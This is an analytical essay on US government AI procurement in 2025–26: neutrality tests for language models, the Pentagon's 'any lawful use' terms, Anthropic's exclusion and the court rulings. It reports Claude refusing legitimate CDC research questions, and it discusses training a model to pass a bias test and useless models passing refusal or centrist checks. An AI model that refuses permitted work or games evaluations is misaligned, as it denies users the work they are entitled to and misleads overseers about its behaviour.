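Measuring both helpfulness and tone matters because a model can look neutral by hedging on every political question. Phan and colleagues found that adding Anthropic's published even-handedness instructions made a model's tone more consistent but its answers less helpful, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The refusal test in the invented cyber contract had a similar weakness because a useless model could pass it.

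Opinion questionnaires, an older method, suit contracts less well. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gave the Political Compass, a quiz of 62 propositions, to eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages, sampling 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other settings. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all shifted the results significantly. A model that answers at random also scores near the centre on average, so a contract that required a centrist result could reward a model for ignoring the questions.

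#### Could one of these tests decide a contract?

Anthropic's test is the closest to something an agency could use, and M-26-04 already mentions the method. If a contract had required a score of 90 per cent, GPT-5 would have failed by one point on the 2025 results. But when GPT-5 graded a sample of the same answers, it disagreed with the original grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 8 per cent of the pairs. Some of those disagreements probably cancel out, but the choice of grader could still decide a close case. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Using human graders wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, since they agreed with each other only 85 per cent of the time in a similar exercise.

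Suppliers could also train their models to pass the test. Phan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on about 1,000 prompts and raised its score on Anthropic's paired prompts from 82 to 98 per cent. Their training prompts differed substantially from Anthropic's, so the model had probably learned something general. The result suggests that a supplier could fix a failing model with fairly little training, and that an agency should keep its own questions secret because a supplier could train on published ones.

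An agency could run a useful test if it fixed the questions, grader, system prompt and model version. Such a test would detect large differences between models and show whether an update had made one worse. Someone would still have to decide which topics are fair opposites and how much difference to allow. These are political choices, and the current rules leave them to whoever writes the test. Phan and colleagues, for example, pair gun control with Second Amendment rights, which few people would dispute, but their pairing of Islam with Christianity as left and right is more debatable.

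### The administration's case for neutral tools

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) presents the order as protection from outputs that put ideology ahead of accuracy. Trump argues in the order that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but has a duty not to buy ones that sacrifice truth to an ideology. This distinction is reasonable because taxpayers of every political view pay for these systems, and an official who uses one to summarise public comments or answer citizens' questions shouldn't pass on a slant that nobody voted for.

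The research gives the administration some support. Phan and colleagues found that every leading model they tested treated left and right unevenly, and users can rarely see this in a single answer. Some critics also accept the goal. Merve Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, calls the principles "great" ones to aim for, although her organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, has campaigned for much stronger controls.

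The light documentation requirements can also be defended. No accepted test of neutrality exists, so requiring a fixed score could lock in a bad test. Asking for documents instead lets agencies learn what suppliers can provide and lets small suppliers bid without paying for an elaborate evaluation.

### Vague terms and pressure on speech

Critics object that an official can read "ideological dogmas" to mean whatever the current administration dislikes. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026) argues that because "political bias" and "truthfulness" are open to dispute, the order lets the government use contracts to discipline developers whose models pursue progressive goals. In August 2026 the privacy group EPIC (2026) and three allies objected similarly to the neutrality wording in a draft clause from the General Services Administration, warning that the government could use its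 own benchmarks for undefined terms to judge compliance, and that developers might alter their models to suit whoever is in power.

Suppliers get a chance to correct a problem before they lose a contract, and the Energy Department must act "reasonably" when it finds a failure. These protections make sudden punishment less likely, but developers still don't know in advance what to build. A company that can't predict the standard may choose the answers least likely to annoy the officials it sells to.

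A ruling on another Trump order shows that definitions can matter a great deal. Executive Order 14398 bars federal contractors from "racially discriminatory DEI activities", which it defines as "disparate treatment based on race or ethnicity". In October 2026 a federal court in Maryland refused to block the order, largely because that definition has a settled meaning in existing law. The judge said that without it the ban might well have violated the First Amendment, according to the National Law Review's *Court Refuses to Block Executive Order Barring ‘Racially Discriminatory DEI Activities’* (2026). M-26-04 has no comparable definition of an ideological dogma. The comparison isn't exact, because the DEI order governs how contractors treat people, while the neutrality rule describes a product the government buys.

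The effect on speech also depends on whether developers make a separate version for the government. They could often adjust the system prompt for federal users and leave the public version unchanged. But retraining a model changes it for everyone who uses that version, and maintaining two versions costs money. Trump urged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology, so his stated aim went beyond federal purchases. Fortune (2025) reported that companies across the sector had to adapt to the new rules just as complaints about bias had become a business risk.

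### Compliance by paperwork

Hickok mainly objects that the rules are too weak to produce the neutrality they require. M-26-04 doesn't specify how detailed a model card must be, so suppliers can answer in generalities. It also relies on suppliers' own tests, although a companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, calls for independent evaluation. She calls the "to the extent practicable" wording for existing contracts a "massive loophole", since most of the large developers already had federal contracts. For example, xAI had signed an 18-month deal in September 2025 to supply its Grok models for $0.42 per agency.

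The Energy Department's letter answers some of these objections by requiring validation before a system goes into use and listing independent testing among the ways to verify compliance. Hickok also objects that complaints about outputs usually go only to the supplier, but M-26-04 separately requires agencies to create a reporting process for their own staff. Her point about existing contracts is harder to answer. The administration wanted agencies to adopt AI quickly, and suspending the main suppliers during a review would have slowed adoption.

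### Enforcement by December 2026

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Hickok wrote in March 2026 that the administration had yet to impose any. Her organisation and others had complained to OMB that Grok broke the order, citing its outputs about a "white genocide" in South Africa and its repetition of Holocaust denial talking points. The government kept expanding its use of Grok, including on a Pentagon platform open to more than 3 million military and civilian staff.

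Anthropic's test wouldn't have resolved that complaint, because it checks whether a model treats opposing requests alike, not whether its history is right. Grok 4 scored 96 per cent on it. Phan and colleagues later gave Grok 4.3 only 53 per cent on the same set of pairs, but they used a newer model and may have used different settings, so the lower score doesn't show that Grok had become more biased. To act on the complaint, an agency would have needed a separate test of historical accuracy, which the truth-seeking principle calls for but M-26-04 doesn't supply.

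No agency appears to have publicly penalised a supplier under the order by early December 2026. Agencies could have sent notices or negotiated corrections in private, and many contracts may have contained the new terms only briefly. The Energy Department's clause was seven months old, and the Pentagon's templates had been out for less than two months.

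## The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth decided that suppliers' restrictions on the use of their AI models should not bind the military. Unlike the neutrality rule, which concerns a language model's answers, this decision concerned who decides what Pentagon staff may use a model for. Anthropic refused to give up two of its restrictions, and seven weeks later Hegseth moved to exclude the company from defence work.

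### Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January

The Department of War issued three memoranda on 9 January, including its AI strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight. Four of the orders in the AI strategy memorandum directly affect suppliers.

| Order | Due | What it displaced |
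|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" terms in every contract for AI services | 8 July 2026 | Suppliers' own rules on how the military may use their models |
| Benchmarks for "model objectivity" | 9 April 2026 | Tuning that officials judge to be ideological |
| The latest models in service within 30 days of public release | For each new model | Lengthy security approval for each version |
| A monthly Barrier Removal Board | No date given | The power of testing, security and contracting offices to insist on their own rules |

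Hegseth ordered the "any lawful use" terms, writing that the department needs models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Defense One (2026) pointed out that AI would then have to meet only the legal standard that applies to every use of force.

Hegseth also told the Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the department's work on AI, to bring all existing AI policy into line with his memorandum. That put older guidance on "responsible AI" in doubt, including six tenets from 2021 on matters such as oversight, verification and monitoring. The tenets had never been binding, and staff followed them unevenly. GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the department's 300-odd AI projects, and four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report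 shows* (2026). Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The sample was small and some projects were at an early stage, but the office that helps teach the tenets had filled only three of its 10 posts by February.

Hegseth called both objectivity and the 30-day rule a "primary procurement criterion" and didn't rank them. A buyer may have to choose between them, because testing a model for slant takes time and the 30 days start when the supplier releases it. Security approval takes even longer. Hegseth's remedy was reciprocity, in which one office accepts another's approval instead of repeating the work, but this saves no time on a model that no office has examined yet.

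Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is responsible for setting up the Barrier Removal Board. The board gives the Pentagon an effective way to drop requirements that do more harm than good, which the VH-71 programme lacked. However, Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and he didn't ask the board to publish its waivers or to show that a waived test was unnecessary.

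He justified all this by describing military AI as a race in which the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He is probably right about a model that summarises supply reports, but the argument is weaker for Agent Network, one of the memorandum's seven projects. It would use AI agents for tasks ranging from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

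### The negotiation with Anthropic

Anthropic had signed its agreement with the Pentagon in July 2025, six months before the memorandum. Michael took over the department's AI work that August and began examining the contracts he had inherited, according to WTOP News' *Pentagon's chief tech officer says he clashed with AI company Anthropic* (2026).

In early December, Michael asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, what the company would do if hypersonic missiles were flying towards the United States and Claude could help to stop them. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that Amodei's answer outraged Michael. Michael later paraphrased it as "Call us when it happens, and we'll work it out then", in remarks quoted by NDTV Profit's *'Can't Use AI To Defend From Missile Attack'*. When he described the talks on a podcast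 in March, Anthropic responded that it had never objected to particular military operations or tried to limit the use of its technology "in an ad hoc manner".

By mid-February the Pentagon was pressing four leading developers to let it use their models for "all lawful purposes", even weapons development, intelligence collection and battlefield operations, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Michael assured DefenseScoop that the department would obey existing law on surveillance and security, but said it would not let suppliers set its operating rules.

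This did not satisfy Amodei, who wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance whether or not the law allowed them. A court later released the two men's emails. In *Anthropic*, a report on the emails for The Next Web, Constantin (2026) found that Amodei had held to the same two limits throughout.

Hegseth summoned Amodei to the Pentagon on 24 February, with Anthropic's $200 million agreement at stake, eWeek's *$200M on the Line* (2026) reported. The department also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic drop its limits. Anthropic disclosed this threat in the prospectus for its share sale, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026).

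Anthropic didn't yield by the 27 February deadline, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic has since fought that decision in court. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude but gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out.

The Pentagon could consistently believe that Claude was both indispensable and a hazard, which is how forcing Anthropic to supply it and the designation would respectively have treated it. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes defence leaders realising how much they relied on Anthropic and what would happen if they lost access. If the military can't do without a supplier or overrule it, its dependence is a risk. Replacing Claude took months. In September Michael said that 90 per cent of the classified AI workload had moved away from Anthropic, according to *Top Pentagon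 official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026).

### Who should decide what the military may do

The Pentagon's main argument is about democratic authority. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove Amodei. On the day of the deadline, Michael warned that no private company should be able to dictate the military's options (Lazarus, 2026, *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official*). He has compared Claude to an aircraft that Boeing or Lockheed sells without telling the air force where to fly it. Amodei had said the previous November that he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies" (Fortune, 2026). He was talking about AI safeguards in the absence of regulation, but his concern applies at least as well to decisions about war.

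Michael also argued that a supplier can't foresee every situation its rules will cover. In one of his examples, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a human operator may not be able to pick out the target by eye. He thought an autonomous interceptor would carry little risk in that case because its target would be an incoming weapon in space. In another example, a laser shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. A flat ban on autonomy would apply equally to that laser and to a drone that chooses which people to kill in a crowded city. Michael said the department was developing procedures that allow different levels of autonomy depending on the risk.

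The military also needs to know that a tool will still work in the middle of an operation. Michael said he wanted a partner "who's not going to wig out in the middle". Even if a supplier never withdraws its model, officers may hesitate to build a plan around it when they aren't sure what the supplier's terms mean.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but they don't show that a company must sell a product for uses it considers unsafe. The government had also signed Anthropic's contract in 2025 with restrictions in it. The comparison with aircraft is weak too, because Boeing can't choose the air force's destinations but does tell pilots the speed above which the aircraft may break up. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons is partly a warning of that kind. In Semafor's *Hours after Pentagon bans Anthropic, OpenAI strikes defense deal*, technology editor Albergotti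 called it more like a user-manual issue than a policy dispute, although he blamed Anthropic for the quarrel.

### Gaps in the law and unreliable models

Albergotti thought the surveillance limit was unnecessary because the law already bars the Pentagon from domestic surveillance, but the law has gaps. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought location data from people's phones on the commercial market. Over the previous two and a half years, its staff had looked up Americans in that data for five investigations, without asking a court for a warrant. The agency presumably thought these searches were legal.

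AI could expand the practice from five investigations to mass surveillance. Alex Randall of the Center for Humane Technology, quoted by Freedom Bunker, gives the example of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, which had files on about one in three citizens but too few staff to go through them all. A model could read every file and combine location records with video, finances and browsing habits. If buying the data is lawful, a contract for "any lawful use" allows this until Congress or a court forbids it. Anthropic's limit would have immediately forbidden using Claude for this.

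Anthropic holds that present models aren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, though it does not object to such weapons in principle. If thousands of drones carry the same model, they may all make the same mistake before anyone notices. The later Hugging Face incident, in July, added to this worry, but it involved lightly safeguarded research agents and is little evidence of how often Claude would fail in a weapon.

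Michael's missile example is still a problem for Anthropic. An interceptor that chooses and hits its own target could count as a fully autonomous weapon, though few people would object to it. It isn't obvious what a general language model would add to a 90-second interception, but a ban on fully autonomous weapons needs to define them. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means, so Anthropic and the Pentagon could accept the same wording and then disagree about whether it covers a given interceptor.

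Both sides say they want reliable systems, but they disagree about who should decide whether a system is reliable enough. The Pentagon can argue that its own testers should decide, since they know the mission and Anthropic doesn't. That argument is less reassuring because Hegseth has named testing as one of the things that slow the department down.

### Michael's wider list of restrictions

On 20 November 2026, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company's restrictions went well beyond two uses. He said one restriction was "You can't use our software for battlefield management applications", and another was a ban on weapons development. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his argument that these terms affect the whole supply chain, because the Pentagon's suppliers include weapons developers. In August he had said on a podcast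 that the contract also ruled out using AI to defend against a missile attack.

Anthropic describes its terms differently. In its prospectus, where false statements carry legal penalties, the company says its usage policy bars fully autonomous weapons and "mass surveillance, including mass domestic surveillance". The surveillance ban is slightly broader than the limit in the negotiation because it also covers mass surveillance abroad. Neither this description nor the two limits in Amodei's emails mention battlefield management, missile defence or weapons development.

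Both accounts could be accurate if they describe different times. Michael said he read the contract about six months into the job, which would be around November 2025. Anthropic may have started with a longer list and been defending only two items by February. That would explain his surprise at the contract, but not why he still used the present tense on CNBC nine months after the talks had ended.

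American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to Главком's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian report that relays the Washington Post. This is hard to reconcile with an effective ban on battlefield use. Either the terms allowed this work, or Anthropic didn't enforce them, or "battlefield management" meant something narrower than it appears to. Access also continued after the talks collapsed, which is some evidence against Michael's fear that Anthropic would withdraw its model during an operation.

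His claim about weapons development is more plausible. A prospectus doesn't have to list every contract clause, and one describing a public dispute would naturally focus on the two disputed limits. A ban on weapons development would also affect a missile manufacturer far more than either of those limits would. If the 2025 contract included such a ban, the Pentagon had a stronger practical complaint than most accounts of the dispute suggest.

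### What OpenAI and Google accepted

Fortune reported on 21 February that only xAI had accepted "all lawful purposes". Semafor reported that OpenAI had already agreed to "all lawful uses" on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for its staff, after months of internal debate. OpenAI did not reach an agreement for classified networks until 27 February, which may explain why the two reports differ.

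That night OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company also prohibited domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. He said the department agrees with these principles and "reflects them in law and policy", and that OpenAI had put them into its agreement. Within days OpenAI added further language against domestic surveillance. Google's position is less clear. Michael has said that Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI business makes Grok, are willing to work under the department's standard terms. He mentioned no limits set by Google, so the law may be the only limit on the Pentagon's use of its models.

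The Pentagon punished one company for insisting on two limits and, within hours, signed a deal with another that said it had the same two. It probably treated them differently partly because they wanted different kinds of limits.

| Kind of limit | Example | Who can change it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban in the contract | Anthropic's two limits; OpenAI's added language on surveillance | Both parties, by agreement | The supplier may be unable to see a breach on a classified network |
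| Existing law | "Any lawful use" | Congress and the courts | The law may allow what the supplier wanted to prevent |
| Department policy | The Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons | The department | The customer can rewrite its own limit |
| Technical control | A model trained to refuse certain requests | The supplier, unless the government must approve changes | It may block lawful requests or fail against determined users |

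Altman says OpenAI's limits rest partly on department policy. This matters for autonomous weapons because the main rule is a Pentagon directive that the Pentagon can revise. The Barrier Removal Board's power to waive "non-statutory requirements" is worded in a way that could cover the directive too. Later revisions will loosen OpenAI's limit if its agreement refers to the policy as amended, but not if it refers to the policy in force on the day of signing.

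People familiar with OpenAI's thinking told Semafor that the company was comfortable because it had built so many safeguards into its models. Unlike a contract term, a trained refusal works even when nobody at the company can see the request. But it also conflicts with what Hegseth asked for, because an officer whose lawful request is refused by the model is no better off than one whose request is forbidden by a usage policy. The Pentagon may not mind while refusals are rare, but OpenAI can't count on that.

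Politics probably contributed as well. Semafor traced the bad relations between Anthropic and the administration to 2025, when the company lobbied against a provision that would have overridden state regulation of AI.

### The June memorandum on supplier control

On 5 June 2026 Trump extended the argument to all the national security agencies, including the intelligence services, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). (The General Services Administration was drafting a related clause for civilian agencies.) The memorandum addresses the power a supplier keeps after delivering a model, but never uses the phrase "any lawful use".

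Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that the military depends on, without the government's knowledge and approval. The punctuation leaves some doubt about whether the exception for approval applies to all of these acts or only to modifications.

This requirement covers what a supplier is able to do, even if the supplier never does it. A company that runs a model in its own data centre can always switch it off. A contract can forbid or penalise this, but the company would keep the ability unless the agency ran its own copy of the model on computers it controls. NSPM-11 lets agencies use "contractual clauses or other means", so in practice officials may accept a contractual promise.

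The rule has a sound security rationale. If a company can disable a military system remotely, an enemy who breaks into the company could do the same. Soldiers also need to know that their tools will remain available. But the supplier is often the first to learn of a fault. If Anthropic or OpenAI found that a model in military use could be tricked into misidentifying targets, it would have to wait for officials to approve the repair and couldn't suspend the model in the meantime.

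The rule is also in tension with the 30-day target for new models. Every new version is presumably a material modification, so officials would have to quickly understand each one well enough to approve it.

#### Reliable and controllable, by what test?

Trump also required systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defined each term. A reliable system can perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. A robust system maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended use. A steerable system lets people shape its internal behaviour towards a set of objectives. A controllable system lets people monitor it and its results and take corrective action.

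These definitions are better than any in the neutrality rules, but they still don't set an acceptable number of failures. The phrase "as required" leaves that number to another document. The memorandum ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence services to submit standard test methods within 120 days, by 3 October. They may classify the methods, in which case outsiders could not check what passing a test means.

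Anthropic could cite the reliability requirement in its own defence. If Claude isn't reliable enough to fire a weapon unsupervised, using it that way would break the president's memorandum as well as the company's policy. But the memorandum lets the government decide whether Claude is reliable enough, and it doesn't specify who must do the monitoring that controllability depends on. If suppliers can't intervene, agencies need staff who can. GAO's survey isn't promising, because three officials out of 10 didn't know whether their system would be monitored.

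NSPM-11 forbids agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful" monitoring. The ban leaves the gap that worried Anthropic, because an official can authorise any monitoring the law permits. The memorandum also creates no rights that anyone could enforce against the government in court.

An agency can terminate a supplier that has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy, and the same rule covers subcontractors. If the supplier is needed for national security, the agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year but must report it to the White House within 30 days. Trump had also complained of dependence on single suppliers, and he gave agencies 120 days to change their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt leading models from several. An agency with a second model ready can more easily drop a supplier that breaks the rules. It could also let a supplier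 keep a restriction and use a rival's model for the tasks it forbids, which might have avoided the quarrel with Anthropic.

### The overdue update to Directive 3000.09

NSPM-11 also ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, within 90 days and to review it every year. Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued the original in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), assigns responsibility for developing and using these weapons and sets guidelines to make failures less likely and less harmful. With some exceptions, named senior officials must oversee the weapons from development to use. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the department has said little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons, so outsiders can't tell how strict it is in practice.

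The order could make the update stricter or looser. NSPM-11 requires reliability and "deliberate adoption", which would support strong testing, but it also requires agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. A week after Trump signed it, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried revision, asking how the department would limit the danger if it shortened testing, sped up fielding or reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026).

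The 90-day deadline, which NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* had noted in advance, passed on 3 September. The update was still pending when Tan wrote in late July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December 2026, though it may have finished a version without releasing it. The 2023 directive remains the policy until a new text takes effect.

The department has moved faster on the weapons themselves. On 30 September Hegseth created Project Agincourt, a one-year effort to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. A day later the Army issued guidance that calls for autonomous combat vehicles and "autonomous fires" by the 2028 fiscal year, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*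 (Vincent, 2026) reports that the project's leaders plan to nominate a commander by 7 January. Military planners are therefore deciding on staff, money and equipment before they know what the revised rules will require.

American diplomats have resisted similar requirements abroad. At United Nations talks in Geneva in September, the US and Russian delegations had the words "predictably" and "reliably" removed from a draft agreement on autonomous weapons, according to three people who described the closed sessions to the Washington Post. They also removed a requirement that a person check any target chosen by AI before a strike. The United States may want reliable weapons but not want a treaty to define reliability for it. That would be close to its position with Anthropic, which was that a supplier should not set such requirements for it.

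Congress could set limits that the department can't rewrite. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a first step in July, a Senate panel's approval of rules on AI and autonomous weapons. If such rules became law, they would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it used, and the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them.

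## The courts on Anthropic's exclusion from defence contracts

After Anthropic refused to allow "any lawful use" of Claude, the Pentagon moved to keep the company's products out of other suppliers' defence work, which went beyond the usual consequence of losing the sale. It did so through designations under two similarly worded statutes. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation, and in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other.

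### The posts of 27 February and the designations of 3 March

Hegseth announced the designation on social media on 27 February, about an hour after President Trump posted his own ban on federal use of Claude. Hegseth added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred a company that sells boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customer emails.

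According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Pentagon negotiator Emil Michael afterwards set out the reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. Hegseth made both designations the next day, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

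Congress passed section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code in 2010 because it feared that the global market in information technology had left military systems open to attack. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), gives a similar power to executive agencies in general.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
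| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What the law protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence or for commanding forces | "Covered articles", mainly information technology, and the information on them |
| What the Pentagon may do | Exclude the supplier, as contractor or subcontractor, from purchases for those systems | Exclude the supplier's products from its contracts and subcontracts |
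| Main safeguards | A written finding that milder measures aren't reasonably available, and an explanation to Congress | Advance notice to the supplier, and a finding that milder measures aren't reasonably available |
| Result in court | Struck down on 27 August | Upheld on 25 September |

Neither statute supports a ban on all commercial activity. Section 3252 doesn't even cover equipment that a contractor buys incidentally to a defence contract. Government lawyers conceded in the San Francisco case that Hegseth had no statutory basis for that part of his post, but he never withdrew it.

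### The San Francisco ruling

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation in March, and ruled on them fully on 27 August. Michael had argued in his memorandum that Anthropic's terms gave it "an operational veto" and so met the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. Lin disagreed, reading the definition as aimed at an adversary's "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms".

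Michael had also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic answered with sworn evidence that the government didn't rebut. Once the company hands over a finished model, it can't see the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can update it only by training a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before the department approves it.

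The government dropped the claim about interference during an operation and argued instead that Anthropic might hide changes in a future model before delivering it. Lin replied that the department decides whether to install each new model, and that many software suppliers could try the same thing. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

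Hegseth was also required to consider less intrusive measures. He wrote that none were reasonably available, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record to show that anyone had considered them. His six identical letters to congressional committees omitted the discussion of alternatives that the statute requires.

#### Punishment for speech

Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which violated the First Amendment. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it shows that it would have done the same without the speech.

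Lin relied partly on the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one factor that raised the risk. She also pointed out that the department had accepted Anthropic's two restrictions for two years and had given the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

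The timing is less clear than Lin's ruling suggests. On 24 February, Hegseth threatened to impose the designation if Anthropic refused "all lawful uses". Amodei published his statement refusing the Pentagon's terms two days later, so the refusal alone might have been enough to prompt the designation. The department's earlier tolerance isn't conclusive either, since it began demanding the new term only in autumn 2025. However, Hegseth made his threat after newspapers had begun covering the dispute in January. The government also told Lin that it feared secret changes to Claude regardless of its contractual rights, so by its own account, signing would not have removed the danger.

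Lin also found a breach of due process. The government had publicly barred Anthropic without first giving it the reasons or a chance to answer them, and had shown no emergency that justified the haste. A hearing might have mattered, because Anthropic could have corrected the department's mistake about the company's access to deployed models.

The ruling permanently blocked the section 3252 designation, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity. MeriTalk noted that the department could still choose a different supplier by lawful means. Lin rejected a separate claim that Trump's order had violated the separation of powers.

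### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Anthropic challenged the section 4713 designation in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. In April, the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of the three judges suggested at the May hearing that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of Anthropic could justify the designation.

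Those two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, formed the majority on 25 September. Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

#### The evidence that Claude might refuse

The majority asked only whether Hegseth's finding was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the two incidents the court relied on. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms of use.

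Lin's account of the record makes both incidents look less serious. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the ordinary commercial Claude rather than Claude Gov, the version for national security work. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem. Michael's evidence about the operation was that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in it while talking to a software vendor. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

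The CDC refusals still show that safeguards meant for the public can obstruct legitimate government work. They are weaker evidence about Claude Gov, because its monitoring can't block a request or change the model's behaviour. The model may refuse some requests because of its training, however.

#### Training as manipulation

The government had given up its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed Claude, so the majority needed another way for the company to "manipulate" the product, and it settled on training. According to a law-firm account on Mondaq, the majority reasoned that a developer's training decisions affect which requests a model will carry out, and that these effects persist after delivery. Training can therefore limit a military operation even if the developer never touches the model again.

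*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the court also relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to push updates. That ground is weaker if, as the San Francisco record shows, the department tests and approves every replacement model.

#### Why the majority required no hostile motive

Anthropic argued that "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts and should cover only similar acts. The majority held that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. It didn't dispute Lin's view that section 3252 requires a bad motive, but pointed to the different wording of section 4713.

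Both readings have some support in the text. "Any person" is broader than "an adversary", "manipulate" is more neutral than "subvert", and "maliciously" directly modifies only one item in the list. But if "manipulate" covers every design choice that limits what a product can do, the rest of the list adds little, and a supplier that programs a drone not to fly above a safe height would be manipulating it.

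Henderson thought that section 4713 required the same kind of malicious intent as section 3252. She said the history of section 4713 concerned hostile states rather than a contractor openly enforcing its own terms (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

#### The missed notice

The department hadn't given Anthropic the advance notice that FASCSA requires. The majority called this a harmless error, meaning one that didn't affect the result. Anthropic had been able to respond after the designation, and its answers hadn't changed Hegseth's mind.

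The majority had a practical reason not to send the case back, since Hegseth would probably have made the same decision again. But he had ended his 27 February post with "This decision is final", and officials are much less likely to be persuaded once they have committed themselves publicly. If courts treat his later refusal to change course as proof that earlier notice wouldn't have helped, agencies can skip the notice at little risk.

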